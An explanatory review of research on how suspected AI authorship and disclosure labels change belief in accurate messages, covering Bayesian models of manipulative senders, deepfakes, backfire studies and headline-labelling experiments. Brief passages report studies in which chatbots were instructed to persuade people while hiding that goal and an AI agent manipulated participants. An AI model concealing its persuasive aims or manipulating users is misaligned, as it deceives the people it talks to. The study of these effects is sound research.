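# How suspicion of AI authorship affects belief in true messages

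## What it means for a true message to be counterproductive

People judge a message partly by its source, so they may believe an accurate message less when they suspect that an artificial intelligence (AI) system wrote it or that somebody is using a machine to steer them. Researchers study this effect mainly through experiments in which different groups read the same text, or talk to the same chatbot, under different labels and warnings. The results also bear on law, because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the logic of that rule. Suspicion may only reduce how much people learn from a true message. It may also push their beliefs away from the truth, in which case the message is counterproductive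 and the sender would have done better to say nothing.

Suppose a health agency correctly advises people in a post not to wash raw chicken, because splashing water spreads bacteria. A researcher shows the post to two randomly chosen groups and tells only one of them that AI wrote it. Before reading, both groups rate their belief that washing chicken is risky at an average of 50 out of 100. Afterwards, the group told nothing about the author averages 62. If the group told that AI wrote the post averages 56, the post still moved its readers toward the truth. The post would be counterproductive for that group if its average fell to 45, because its readers would then be further from the truth than before they read it.

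### True, honest and not misleading

A message is true if what it states is correct, and honestly meant if the sender believes it and is not trying to create a false impression. A nurse who passes on outdated advice in good faith is honest but wrong, and a swindler can tell the truth by accident.

A true message can also mislead. If a tablet cuts the number of heart attacks from two in every thousand patients to one, an advertisement that it halves the risk is accurate, but a reader who learns nothing else will probably overrate the tablet. Deceiving people with true statements is usually called paltering, and a chatbot is well suited to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. Even if every fact it offered was correct, the conversation would still have been one-sided.

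A listener who resists a string of true statements is not always making a mistake, because true statements can mislead. Suspicion is clearly harmful when the message is true and not misleading, like the advice about chicken.

### Who wrote it, and who people think wrote it

Perceived authorship is who or what the reader thinks produced a message, rightly or wrongly. Actual authorship affects readers through the text itself, which may be clearer or duller depending on who wrote it, while perceived authorship affects them through their ideas about the source. These effects can be opposite. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40 trusted AI-written health information more than text from human professionals, whatever the label, but they also trusted text labelled as human more than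 text labelled as AI.

An experiment has to vary both the label and the material to separate their effects. Researchers who change only the label learn nothing about the effect of the material, and if they change only the material, they don't control what people believe about its origin. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, make this argument about pictures of faces. They showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces, each with no label, an AI label or a human label. Brain responses varied with the label but did not differ clearly between generated and real faces.

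Suspicion that a machine is the author can come from a label, from the reader's own guess, or from someone else's accusation.

An identity disclosure is a label telling people that AI made the content or that they are talking to an AI. It can change who people think the author is only if they are in some doubt. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, including the group that saw no label. Nearly 30% of that unlabelled group misremembered seeing one. Readers of a written text have fewer clues. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans AI-written policy messages. In the group that saw no label, 39% thought a human had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In another group, which saw the same messages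 falsely labelled as written by a human expert, 89.3% believed the label.

Most people can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants spotted AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. People who write with AI every day do much better, at least on non-fiction. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers accused two books, from 2018 and 2019, of being AI-written, though both came out before ChatGPT. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by their main evidence, seven offered none. People seem to be starting to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for flat prose.

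When a reader posts a guess that a text was written by AI, other readers see it as an accusation. Half of the critical reviews that Dibia collected for one bestseller, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, alleged AI authorship, and Amazon displayed them prominently because other customers had voted them helpful. On the social network X, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to other people's posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that about 11% of the notes it examined refer to AI, compared with less than 1% of posts. Many of these notes are presumably right. But accusers can claim more than their evidence supports, according to earlier research on 140 Reddit art forums described in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). Some also have a motive to accuse falsely, because they benefit from having genuine evidence dismissed as fake, an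 advantage scholars call the liar's dividend.

### Fear of error and fear of manipulation

A reader who thinks a machine wrote the chicken post may worry that the machine got its facts wrong, or that someone is using the machine to manipulate people. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) made the same distinction for human speakers, who can misinform others by accident or on purpose. They consider deliberate misinformation the larger problem because other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. A speaker who wants a certain effect does best to choose whatever information will produce it, true or false.

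Public warnings about AI often mix worries about error with worries about manipulation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "sometimes make honest mistakes" and can also have motives beyond giving accurate information. Checking the facts addresses the worry about error but not the one about manipulation, because a message can leave out the facts that matter even if every fact it states is correct.

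People seem to distinguish competence from motive. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) who learned that an AI agent had been manipulating them mainly lost trust in its good faith, and did not necessarily think it less capable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an identity disclosure barely changed the sense of manipulation. Adding an intent disclosure, a notice that an AI has been instructed to persuade people and what it is meant to persuade them of, raised that sense by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale.

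Doubts about an AI's ability overlap with doubts about its motives. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measured trust in an AI assistant by its perceived ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it appears to have the user's interests in mind). Users who thought the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three. The association was strongest for ability (a standardised coefficient of 0.651) and weakest for benevolence (0.364). An experiment that asks one general question about "trust" will therefore combine worries that call for different responses.

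### Four possible costs

Let S be the average belief in a true claim among people who receive no message, U the average among people who receive the message without suspicion, and L the average among people who receive it under suspicion. Discounting means that L lies between S and U, so the message still moves belief towards the truth, but less than it would have without suspicion. Backfire means that L is lower than S. If L equals S, the message had no effect on average belief. In the chicken example, S is 50 and U is 62, so an L of 56 is discounting by half and an L of 45 is backfire.

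A comparison of labelled and unlabelled messages gives only L and U. It can reveal discounting, but to detect backfire researchers also need S, from a group that gets no message or at least from a measurement of belief beforehand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes before and after. Support for the policy that the chatbot promoted rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any notice and by 6.3 points after the intent disclosure, which is the pattern of discounting. (Support for a policy is not true or false in the way that advice about chicken is, so the result shows the size of a discount and leaves open whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.)

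Before-and-after measures can mistake drift for persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Orchinik and Rand set their chatbot to argue against each participant's starting position, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle. Drift and persuasion therefore mostly moved answers in the same direction, and the researchers warn that their change scores do not measure persuasion cleanly. Their comparison between people with and without a warning is sound, and it shows that the warning reduced the shift by about half. But if the drift was large, the apparent smaller gain among warned people could conceal a small backfire.

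The two remaining harms, which extend beyond the message itself, are damage to the sender's reputation and spillover, where suspicion of one message lowers belief in other messages or sources. After the intent disclosure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Evidence on the extent of spillover is mixed. Trust in AI in general fell among all participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* after they had dealt with a manipulative agent, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning produced no significant fall. Spillover can also include withdrawal. In interviews for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), contributors to these communities said they disengaged, or asked for stricter moderation, when they suspected automation.

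When a message backfires, saying nothing would have been better, at least for belief in that claim. Discounting alone never makes silence better, although it can be a reason to change the messenger or the wording. Harm to reputation and spillover can make silence better if they outweigh the gain. Suppose the chicken post raises belief by 6 points but lowers belief in each of the agency's next ten accurate posts by 1 point. The net loss is 4 points, even though nobody's belief in the claim about chicken has fallen. This arithmetic assumes that all the claims matter equally, which they seldom do. A small loss of belief in an evacuation notice could outweigh a large gain on kitchen hygiene.

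### What the experiments measure

A credibility rating is a recipient's stated judgment of how accurate or reliable a message is. Change in belief is the difference between what recipients think about the subject before and after the message. Sharing intention is how likely recipients say they are to pass the message on. Gallegos and colleagues recorded all three on scales from 0 to 100, using support for a policy in place of belief.

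The measures need not move together. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Belief before (0–100) | Belief after (0–100) | Change | Accuracy rating of the post (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Post without a label | 50 | 62 | +12 | 4.0 |
| Post with an AI label | 50 | 62 | +12 | 3.6 |

A researcher who collected only the last column would report that the label had damaged the post, but the belief columns show no damage. The rating is about the post and the belief question is about chicken, so a reader can rate the post lower because of its author and still accept the point about splashing water, which makes sense whoever explains it. Similarly, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that among 3,861 British adults, an AI label slightly lowered accuracy ratings of a news article but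 not support for the policy it described. Two ratings can also respond differently to the same disclosure. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but did not change the rated quality of its advice.

Whether people intend to share a message is a poor measure of whether they believe it. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng's *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* describes a study in which American Democrats and Republicans could tell true political claims from false ones quite well when asked directly, but did no better than chance when asked which claims they would share.

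### Why believing less is not judging better

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that researchers should judge interventions such as warnings by discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. If people rate their belief in true items at 70 on average and in false items at 40, discernment is 30. A warning that lowers both ratings by 10 points makes people believe false messages less, but they also believe true messages less and are no better at telling the two apart, so discernment is still 30.

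Such a uniform fall in belief can do net harm, because true content is far more common than false content. In an imaginary feed with 95 true posts and 5 false ones, it moves readers away from the truth 95 times and towards it 5 times. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) calls the extreme form "cynicism", in which people believe nothing, not even true evidence, and treats it as a failure on a par with credulity. Ordinary measures against misinformation already have some of this effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that these measures also made people more sceptical.

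Gawronski and colleagues express the same idea with signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish two kinds of things. Let H be the share of true items that a person accepts and F the share of false items. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Truth sensitivity is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the acceptance threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A person who accepts 69% of true items and 31% of false ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of about 0. If a warning raises c to 0.5 without changing d′, the person accepts 50% of true items and 16% of false ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates narrows from 38 percentage points to 34 even though d′ stays the same, so a study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses.

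A higher threshold is easy to mistake for greater skill at telling true from false. Gawronski and colleagues cite games that train players to recognise manipulation techniques. The games reduced acceptance of misinformation, but a later reanalysis attributed this to higher thresholds and found no improvement in truth sensitivity. People also set a lower threshold for claims that suit their existing views. Suspicion of AI could widen that difference if readers suspect AI authorship mainly when a message is unwelcome. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both true and false items among the welcome messages and among the unwelcome ones.

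## How a rational listener should treat a source that may be manipulating

Some senders really are trying to manipulate their readers, and a sensible reader with good reason to suspect this believes a message less than usual. The reader can use probability theory to work out how much less, and whether the suspicion only weakens a true message as evidence or turns it into evidence against its own claim.

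### What a message is worth when some senders are dishonest

Suppose a reader reads the post about raw chicken and doesn't know who wrote it. Let H be its claim that washing chicken is risky. The reader thinks that a share q of the possible senders are honest, and that honest senders get such things right with probability a. Honest senders therefore assert H with probability a if it is true and 1 − a if it is false. The other senders are manipulators, who assert H with probability m₁ if it is true and m₀ if it is false.

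The likelihood ratio of the post is how much more probable it is if H is true than if H is false:

LR = [qa + (1 − q)m₁] / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)m₀]

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds on H by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises belief in H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.30 in H, or odds of 3 to 7, and receives a message asserting H. Suppose also that honest senders are right 95% of the time. If all senders are honest, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and belief rises to 0.89. If one sender in ten is a manipulator who asserts H whether or not it is true (m₁ = m₀ = 1), the ratio drops to 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6, and belief rises only to 0.74. If half the senders are such manipulators, belief rises only to 0.44.

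When manipulators favour falsehoods, hearing H asserted can lower a rational listener's belief in it. Suppose manipulators assert H with probability 0.1 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. If only 30% of senders are honest, the likelihood ratio is 0.355/0.645, or about 0.55, and belief falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

| Share of honest senders (q) | Belief if manipulators always assert H | Belief if manipulators favour falsehoods |
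|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, belief never falls below 0.30, however few senders are honest. Manipulators who would post the same thing whether it was true or false add the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which pulls the ratio towards 1 but never past it. Their posts give the reader no reason to change belief in either direction. A rational reader therefore discounts a message if the sender may be indifferent to the truth, but the message backfires only if the reader believes the sender prefers falsehood.

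Even that belief is not enough if honest senders are common. The ratio falls below 1 only if (1 − q)(m₀ − m₁) is greater than q(2a − 1). With the numbers above, this happens when fewer than 47% of senders are honest. If manipulators always asserted H when it was false and never when it was true, the threshold would be 53%, so a reader who thinks that 45% of senders always lie should still be slightly more confident in H after reading the post.

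Doubts about a sender's competence have the same effect as doubts about indifferent manipulators. If every sender is honest but right only 70% of the time, belief rises from 0.30 to 0.50 instead of 0.89. It would fall only if honest senders were wrong more often than right. So a reader who worries that a chatbot makes mistakes has a reason to discount what it writes, but rarely a reason to believe the opposite.

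A listener might think that a sender prefers falsehood because the sender gains when people believe something false. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another. The customer may take this as a sign that the other car is better, since the dealer may want to get rid of the worse one. An enemy propagandist might have a similar motive. The operator of a campaign chatbot usually doesn't, because they want people to support the policy whether the arguments for it are good or bad. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them halved its effect without reversing it, which is roughly what one would expect if they thought it was indifferent to the truth.

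A reader can reason well and still come to believe a true claim less. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true, and that 30% of senders are honest while the rest favour falsehoods. These senders will assert about 107 of the true claims and 452 of the false ones, so 19% of the asserted claims are true. A reader who lowers their belief in each asserted claim from 0.30 to 0.19 is therefore exactly right about the batch as a whole, even though the change moves them further from the truth on each of the 107 true claims.

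The main harm comes from misjudging how many senders are honest. If 90% of them are honest, the post justifies a belief of 0.73, but a reader who thinks only 30% are honest ends up at 0.19. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used computer simulations to study this kind of error. The simulated agents reasoned perfectly in every other respect but still did worse when they misjudged the quality of their evidence.

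The formula also treats the senders' habits as fixed, whereas an advisor who wants people to believe it can change how it behaves.

### Judging the claim and the source together

Readers seldom start with a firm estimate of what share of senders are honest, and they judge a source partly by what it tells them. In joint updating, one message changes both belief in the claim and trust in the source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe a woman, Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. Anna doubts the claim, so she should trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, she should also find the claim somewhat more likely than before.

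The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of it. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or completely random, like somebody who tosses a coin to decide what to assert. Let h be the listener's belief in the claim beforehand, and r the probability that the source is reliable. If the random source asserts the claim half the time, then after hearing it the listener should hold

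new belief = h(1 + r) / [h(1 + r) + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

new trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)/2]

A listener's trust in a source rises if the listener already thought its claim more likely than not, and falls if the listener thought the claim unlikely. For a reader who gives the chicken claim a probability of 0.30 and the source a 0.50 chance of being reliable, the post raises belief in the claim to 0.56 but lowers trust in the source to 0.38. If the source then makes an accurate claim about something on which the reader has no opinion, belief in that claim rises from 0.50 to 0.69, rather than to 0.75 as it would have without the chicken post.

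Readers therefore start with little belief in a true but surprising message, and the message also lowers their trust in the sender, which makes them less likely to believe later messages. Marking down the surprising claim again because of that lost trust would count the same surprise twice, since the formula for the new belief already allows for the chance that the source is random.

A sender also benefits from starting with a claim the audience already accepts. If the reader gives the source's first claim a probability of 0.70, trust rises to 0.58, and belief in the next claim rises to 0.79. Merdes and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner would reassess earlier messages whenever a new one arrived, so the order would make no difference in the end. That requires remembering every report a source has made. People who take messages one at a time will be open to order effects that are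 hard to defend as rational.

Backfire is impossible in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because the worst source a listener can imagine is one that answers at random. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for worse sources. A source's reliability can lie anywhere from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and the listener spreads probability over the whole range. If M is the average of that distribution, the likelihood ratio of an assertion is M/(1 − M). When M is below 0.5, the listener treats an assertion as evidence that it is false.

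A single surprise can be enough to cross that line. Suppose a listener's M is exactly 0.5 and the listener thinks middling reliability more likely than either extreme (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2). The chicken claim, with its prior of 0.30, lowers M to 0.46. The source's next accurate claim, about something on which the listener has no view, then lowers belief from 0.50 to 0.46. This backfire is small, but it results from surprise alone, without any evidence that the source lies. A slightly more trusting listener, with an M of 0.60 (parameters 3 and 2), would drop to about 0.57 and keep learning from the source, but more slowly.

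Merdes and colleagues find it problematic that a listener's prior opinions can decide whether a report counts for a claim or against it. They also suggest that if systematic liars are rare, a listener who rules them out from the start may end up with more accurate beliefs than one who sometimes mistakes an honest source for a liar.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust trust in this way. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources such as "Michael, who is a clinical nurse specialist" or "Michael, who is a drug addict" from 0 to 10. Participants then read a claim from that source and rated the source again. An expected claim (one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink) raised the rating by about 0.45 points, and an unexpected one (the best remedy is valium) lowered it by about 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79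 people, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points, but the fall after unexpected claims was only 0.2, too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The loss of trust is therefore less well established than the gain. Valium is also bad advice for a cough, so participants may have lowered their ratings because they thought the claim was wrong.

Listeners could avoid much of this by checking a source's past claims against what happened. The makers of pregnancy tests can do so because it soon becomes clear who was pregnant. Often no such record exists, and listeners can check a source only against their own opinions. Someone with mistaken opinions will then learn to distrust accurate sources, and each accurate message that contradicts those opinions will seem to confirm the distrust. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves this problem.

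### Whether fakes drain recordings of information

Don Fallis applied the same reasoning to video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Deepfakes are realistic videos, made with machine learning, that usually show people doing or saying things they never did or said. Fallis argues that they reduce how much information videos, including genuine ones, carry to viewers. His measure of information, taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is in effect the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the video if the event happened divided by its probability if the event did not happen.

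Fallis draws a comparison with snakes. The bright bands of the venomous coral snake are a good sign of danger until harmless snakes with similar bands move into the area. An animal that can't tell the two apart then learns less from the bands, even though the coral snake hasn't changed.

In a hypothetical example, a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe. Genuine footage surfaces in 10% of cases where politicians take bribes, and somebody fakes such footage in 0.1% of cases, whether or not there was a bribe. The likelihood ratio of a bribery video is then about 100, so a voter who sees one should be 92% sure of the bribe. If faking becomes twenty times as common, the ratio drops to about 6 and the voter should be only 40% sure, which is still higher than the original 10%.

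Fakes can produce backfire if forgers fake an event more often when it did not happen. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) imagines a political campaign that is about to fake a video of an opponent using a slur, but cancels the plan when a genuine one turns up. Such forgers mostly fake events that never happened, because when an event did happen they can hope for real footage. Suppose genuine footage surfaces in 2% of real bribery cases, and forgers fake a video in 1% of those cases and in 5% of cases without a bribe. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.6, so a bribery video is weak evidence of innocence.

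Fallis's critics accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but Atencia-Linares and Artiga deny that this is a serious threat. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), they compare photographs and videos with animal signals, which often stay reliable even though some animals cheat. Hungry nestlings beg honestly because both they and their parents want the hungry ones fed. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web signal their weight by making it vibrate, and a light spider can't produce the vibrations of a heavy one. Some signals take more effort to fake than to send honestly. Rhesus monkeys harass companions who find food and don't call. Atencia-Linares and Artiga find all of these safeguards in photography: most people who take or look at pictures want accurate ones, cameras work largely automatically, a convincing fake takes more effort than a snapshot, and newspapers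 punish photographers who doctor their work.

The argument about effort is weaker now than in 2022, when Atencia-Linares and Artiga could write that a convincing deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of good footage of the target. Video generators have since removed most of these requirements. Written messages never had the same protection, because a false sentence is as easy to write as a true one. The remaining safeguards for text are common interest and punishment, and both depend on the reader having some idea of who the sender is.

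They also argue that whether to trust a source depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A bee loses little by visiting a fake flower without pollen but may starve if it ignores real ones, so it does well to keep visiting flowers even if most are fake. Similarly, people could sensibly go on trusting videos even if most were fake, as long as the fakes were mostly harmless, such as videos of cats doing funny things. But if the fake flowers eat bees, even a few of them make it sensible to avoid all flowers that look like them.

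In the essay *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris replies that viewers can also consider a video's source, because a video is like testimony, whose force depends on who gives it. The same clip is strong evidence if a reputable news organisation broadcasts it and weak evidence if an anonymous account posts it. This was true before deepfakes, since people have always been able to manipulate photographs and film. In the model, a trusted channel draws its messages from a different group of senders, with a much higher q.

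In *Real Fakes*, Harris also argues that whether fakes do harm depends on how likely convincing and relevant fakes are to appear in a given setting, which depends on motive as well as ability. A video of a politician using a slur therefore deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, even though the two are equally easy to fake. The number of fakes in circulation can't be the whole explanation, since a genuine video is poor evidence if somebody could easily have posted a fake instead. The ability to make fakes isn't enough either, because people are always able to lie and we still learn from what they tell us.

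These replies concern fakes that exist or are likely to, but people may also believe that fakes are far more common than they are. Harris mentions that believing fakes can be made might be enough to do the damage, but sets this possibility aside for simplicity. Yet a viewer's belief depends on the q the viewer assumes, whatever the true figure. If 90% of senders are honest but a reader thinks that half are manipulators who always assert H, the reader gives H a probability of 0.44 when it should be 0.74. Atencia-Linares and Artiga give good reasons to think such a reader is mistaken, but these help only if the reader accepts them.

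The argument about consequences holds up better, because it concerns what to do as well as what to believe. A person who thinks a notice about contaminated water is probably fake may still boil the water, since boiling takes little effort and the illness could be serious. Relying on trusted channels works less well, because it doesn't help somebody who distrusts the channels too. Harris gives the example of the Moon landing, which some people dismissed as a fabrication although widely trusted broadcasters had shown it live. Harris also warns that predictions of an "epistemic apocalypse" could fulfil themselves by making people paranoid. Some viewers may suspend judgement about everything they watch, a response that Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, call "a counsel of despair". In the model, such viewers treat every video as having a ratio of 1, so they learn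 nothing from the true ones.

So the critics don't fully answer the case in which people think fakes are more common than they are. In that case, people still mostly discount the messages they receive. However much they overestimate the number of fakes, a true message won't lower their belief in its claim unless they also think that fakers favour false claims.

### How often backfire happens

People sometimes seem to treat a source's claim as evidence that the claim is false. In another of their experiments, Collins and colleagues had 99 people rate how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then told them who had made it and asked again. A reliable source, such as the nurse, raised the rating by about 1.8 points on average, while an unreliable one, such as the drug addict, lowered it by about 0.7. In a repeat with 79 participants, the drop was larger, about 1.7 points. The researchers conclude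 that people are willing to treat some sources as negatively related to the truth, which Olsson's model allows but Bovens and Hartmann's does not.

This is weaker evidence of backfire than it looks. Participants first rated the claim after reading it with no source attached. They may have assumed it came from an ordinary, fairly sensible person, then dropped that assumption when they learned about the drug addict. If so, the fall in their ratings would show only that they had stopped giving the claim the credit they would give such a person. The experiment did not measure the baseline S, belief before any message, which would settle the question.

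Research on factual corrections usually has that baseline, from people who read no correction. Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) popularized the idea that corrections backfire. In one of its experiments, American conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Merdes and colleagues cite this work as a hint that people may treat real sources as anti-reliable, but add that other inferences could be involved. For instance, someone who reads a weak argument may conclude that nobody has a better one.

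Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants. They chose polarised issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that reliably caused it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the field in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and concluded that the effect is not robust. They called for more reliable measures, since random noise in people's answers can look like belief moving the wrong way.

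Backfire is rare, which fits the model well. A conservative who reads a correction in a newspaper may think the journalist is biased, but if the journalist would print the correction whether or not it was true, that bias is only a reason to ignore it. The experiments are less informative about sources that readers believe are actively deceiving them, because most were not designed to create that belief. A reader who thinks a hostile government's machine wrote a health message is more like the customer in the used-car lot than the reader of a newspaper correction, so the general rarity of backfire is less reassuring in that case.

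## What an AI label does to belief in accurate news and policy messages

Labeling a news item as AI-written gives readers more reason to suspect mistakes than lies, so they have reason to discount the item but not to believe the opposite. In experiments, AI labels have slightly lowered how accurate people think headlines are. Labels on longer messages about public policy have had no clear effect on how much the messages change people's minds.

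### Labels on headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 people. In the first, run in 2023, just under 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, with a picture but no named news outlet. Eight were true and came from mainstream outlets, and eight were false and came from fact-checking websites. Participants saw either the original version of each headline or an alternative written by ChatGPT. Half of the participants rated how accurate each headline's claim was, from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"). The others rated how likely they were to share it, also from 1 to 6.

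The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups that saw different labels.

| Group | AI-written headlines | Human-written headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No labels | No labels |
| Correct labels | All labelled as AI | No labels |
| Missing labels | Half labelled as AI | No labels |
| Noisy labels | Half labelled as AI | Half wrongly labelled as AI |
| False labels | False ones labelled as false | False ones labelled as false |

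The groups with missing and noisy labels imitate a real platform, which will overlook some AI-written posts and mislabel some human ones.

The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average. The drop was about the same whether headlines were true or false, and whether journalists or ChatGPT wrote them. Labelling a headline as false lowered ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times as much, so participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

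The AI label lowered belief in true and false headlines about equally, so it didn't help participants tell them apart. It also affected ratings much less than whether the headline was true. In the control group, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on the six-point scale, while correct AI labels lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. Some of that drop may not reflect real doubt, because some participants may have rated headlines as they thought a careful reader should. When asked afterwards, 62% expected such labels to make headlines seem less true to them.

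Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. A news organisation that had ChatGPT rewrite its headlines and labelled them would therefore have received roughly the same accuracy ratings as before. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, which covered 27 European countries, also found AI-written headlines slightly more credible than human-written ones (2.40 against 2.34). The difference between real and fake headlines was again far larger (2.60 against 2.15).

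### What readers think the label means

In their second experiment in 2024, Altay and Gilardi investigated why the label has this effect. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated ten headlines. One group saw AI labels without explanation, and three others first read a definition of "AI-generated". In the weakest definition, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI then improved its clarity and style. In the middle version, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote everything.

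Unexplained labels lowered ratings by 0.10 points on the six-point scale, and labels with the strongest definition, that AI did everything, lowered them by 0.08. Labels with either of the other definitions had no detectable effect. Participants who got no explanation reacted much like those who had read the strongest definition. When asked which of seven possible meanings the label usually has, they agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article".

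The two milder definitions reduced the machine's role and also put a journalist in charge, so the experiment does not show which change removed the penalty. Readers might accept a fully automated article if they knew an editor had checked it. Wording also mattered in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, which reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted".

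These results suggest that the label raises doubts about competence. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) also looked at motive. They showed 207 people a political or non-political news item attributed to either AI or a journalist. Participants found AI less credible than a journalist on both kinds of topic, but the AI label did not make them feel more manipulated. With only about 100 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a small increase in that feeling. Still, the result matches what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for identity disclosure.

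### Labels on policy messages and articles

Unlike headlines, policy messages can include reasons for their claims. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Gallegos and colleagues tested AI-written arguments on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read about one of four proposals: geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for content. The researchers chose issues that people rarely discuss, so that participants would be open to persuasion, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. They told some participants that the text came from "an expert AI model", told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about its author.

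The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, support rose 0.11 points more than with no label and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had not simply overlooked the labels. When the researchers left out people who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.063). That comparison is less trustworthy than the main one, because leaving people out according to how they reacted to the label can make the groups differ in other ways. Among older participants, the message did about 3 points worse with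 the AI label than with the human label. Labels had no such effect in groups defined by party, education, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI.

In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The article was designed to look like a BBC News page, and for half of the participants it ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also made people slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. Support for the policy fell by only 0.02 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

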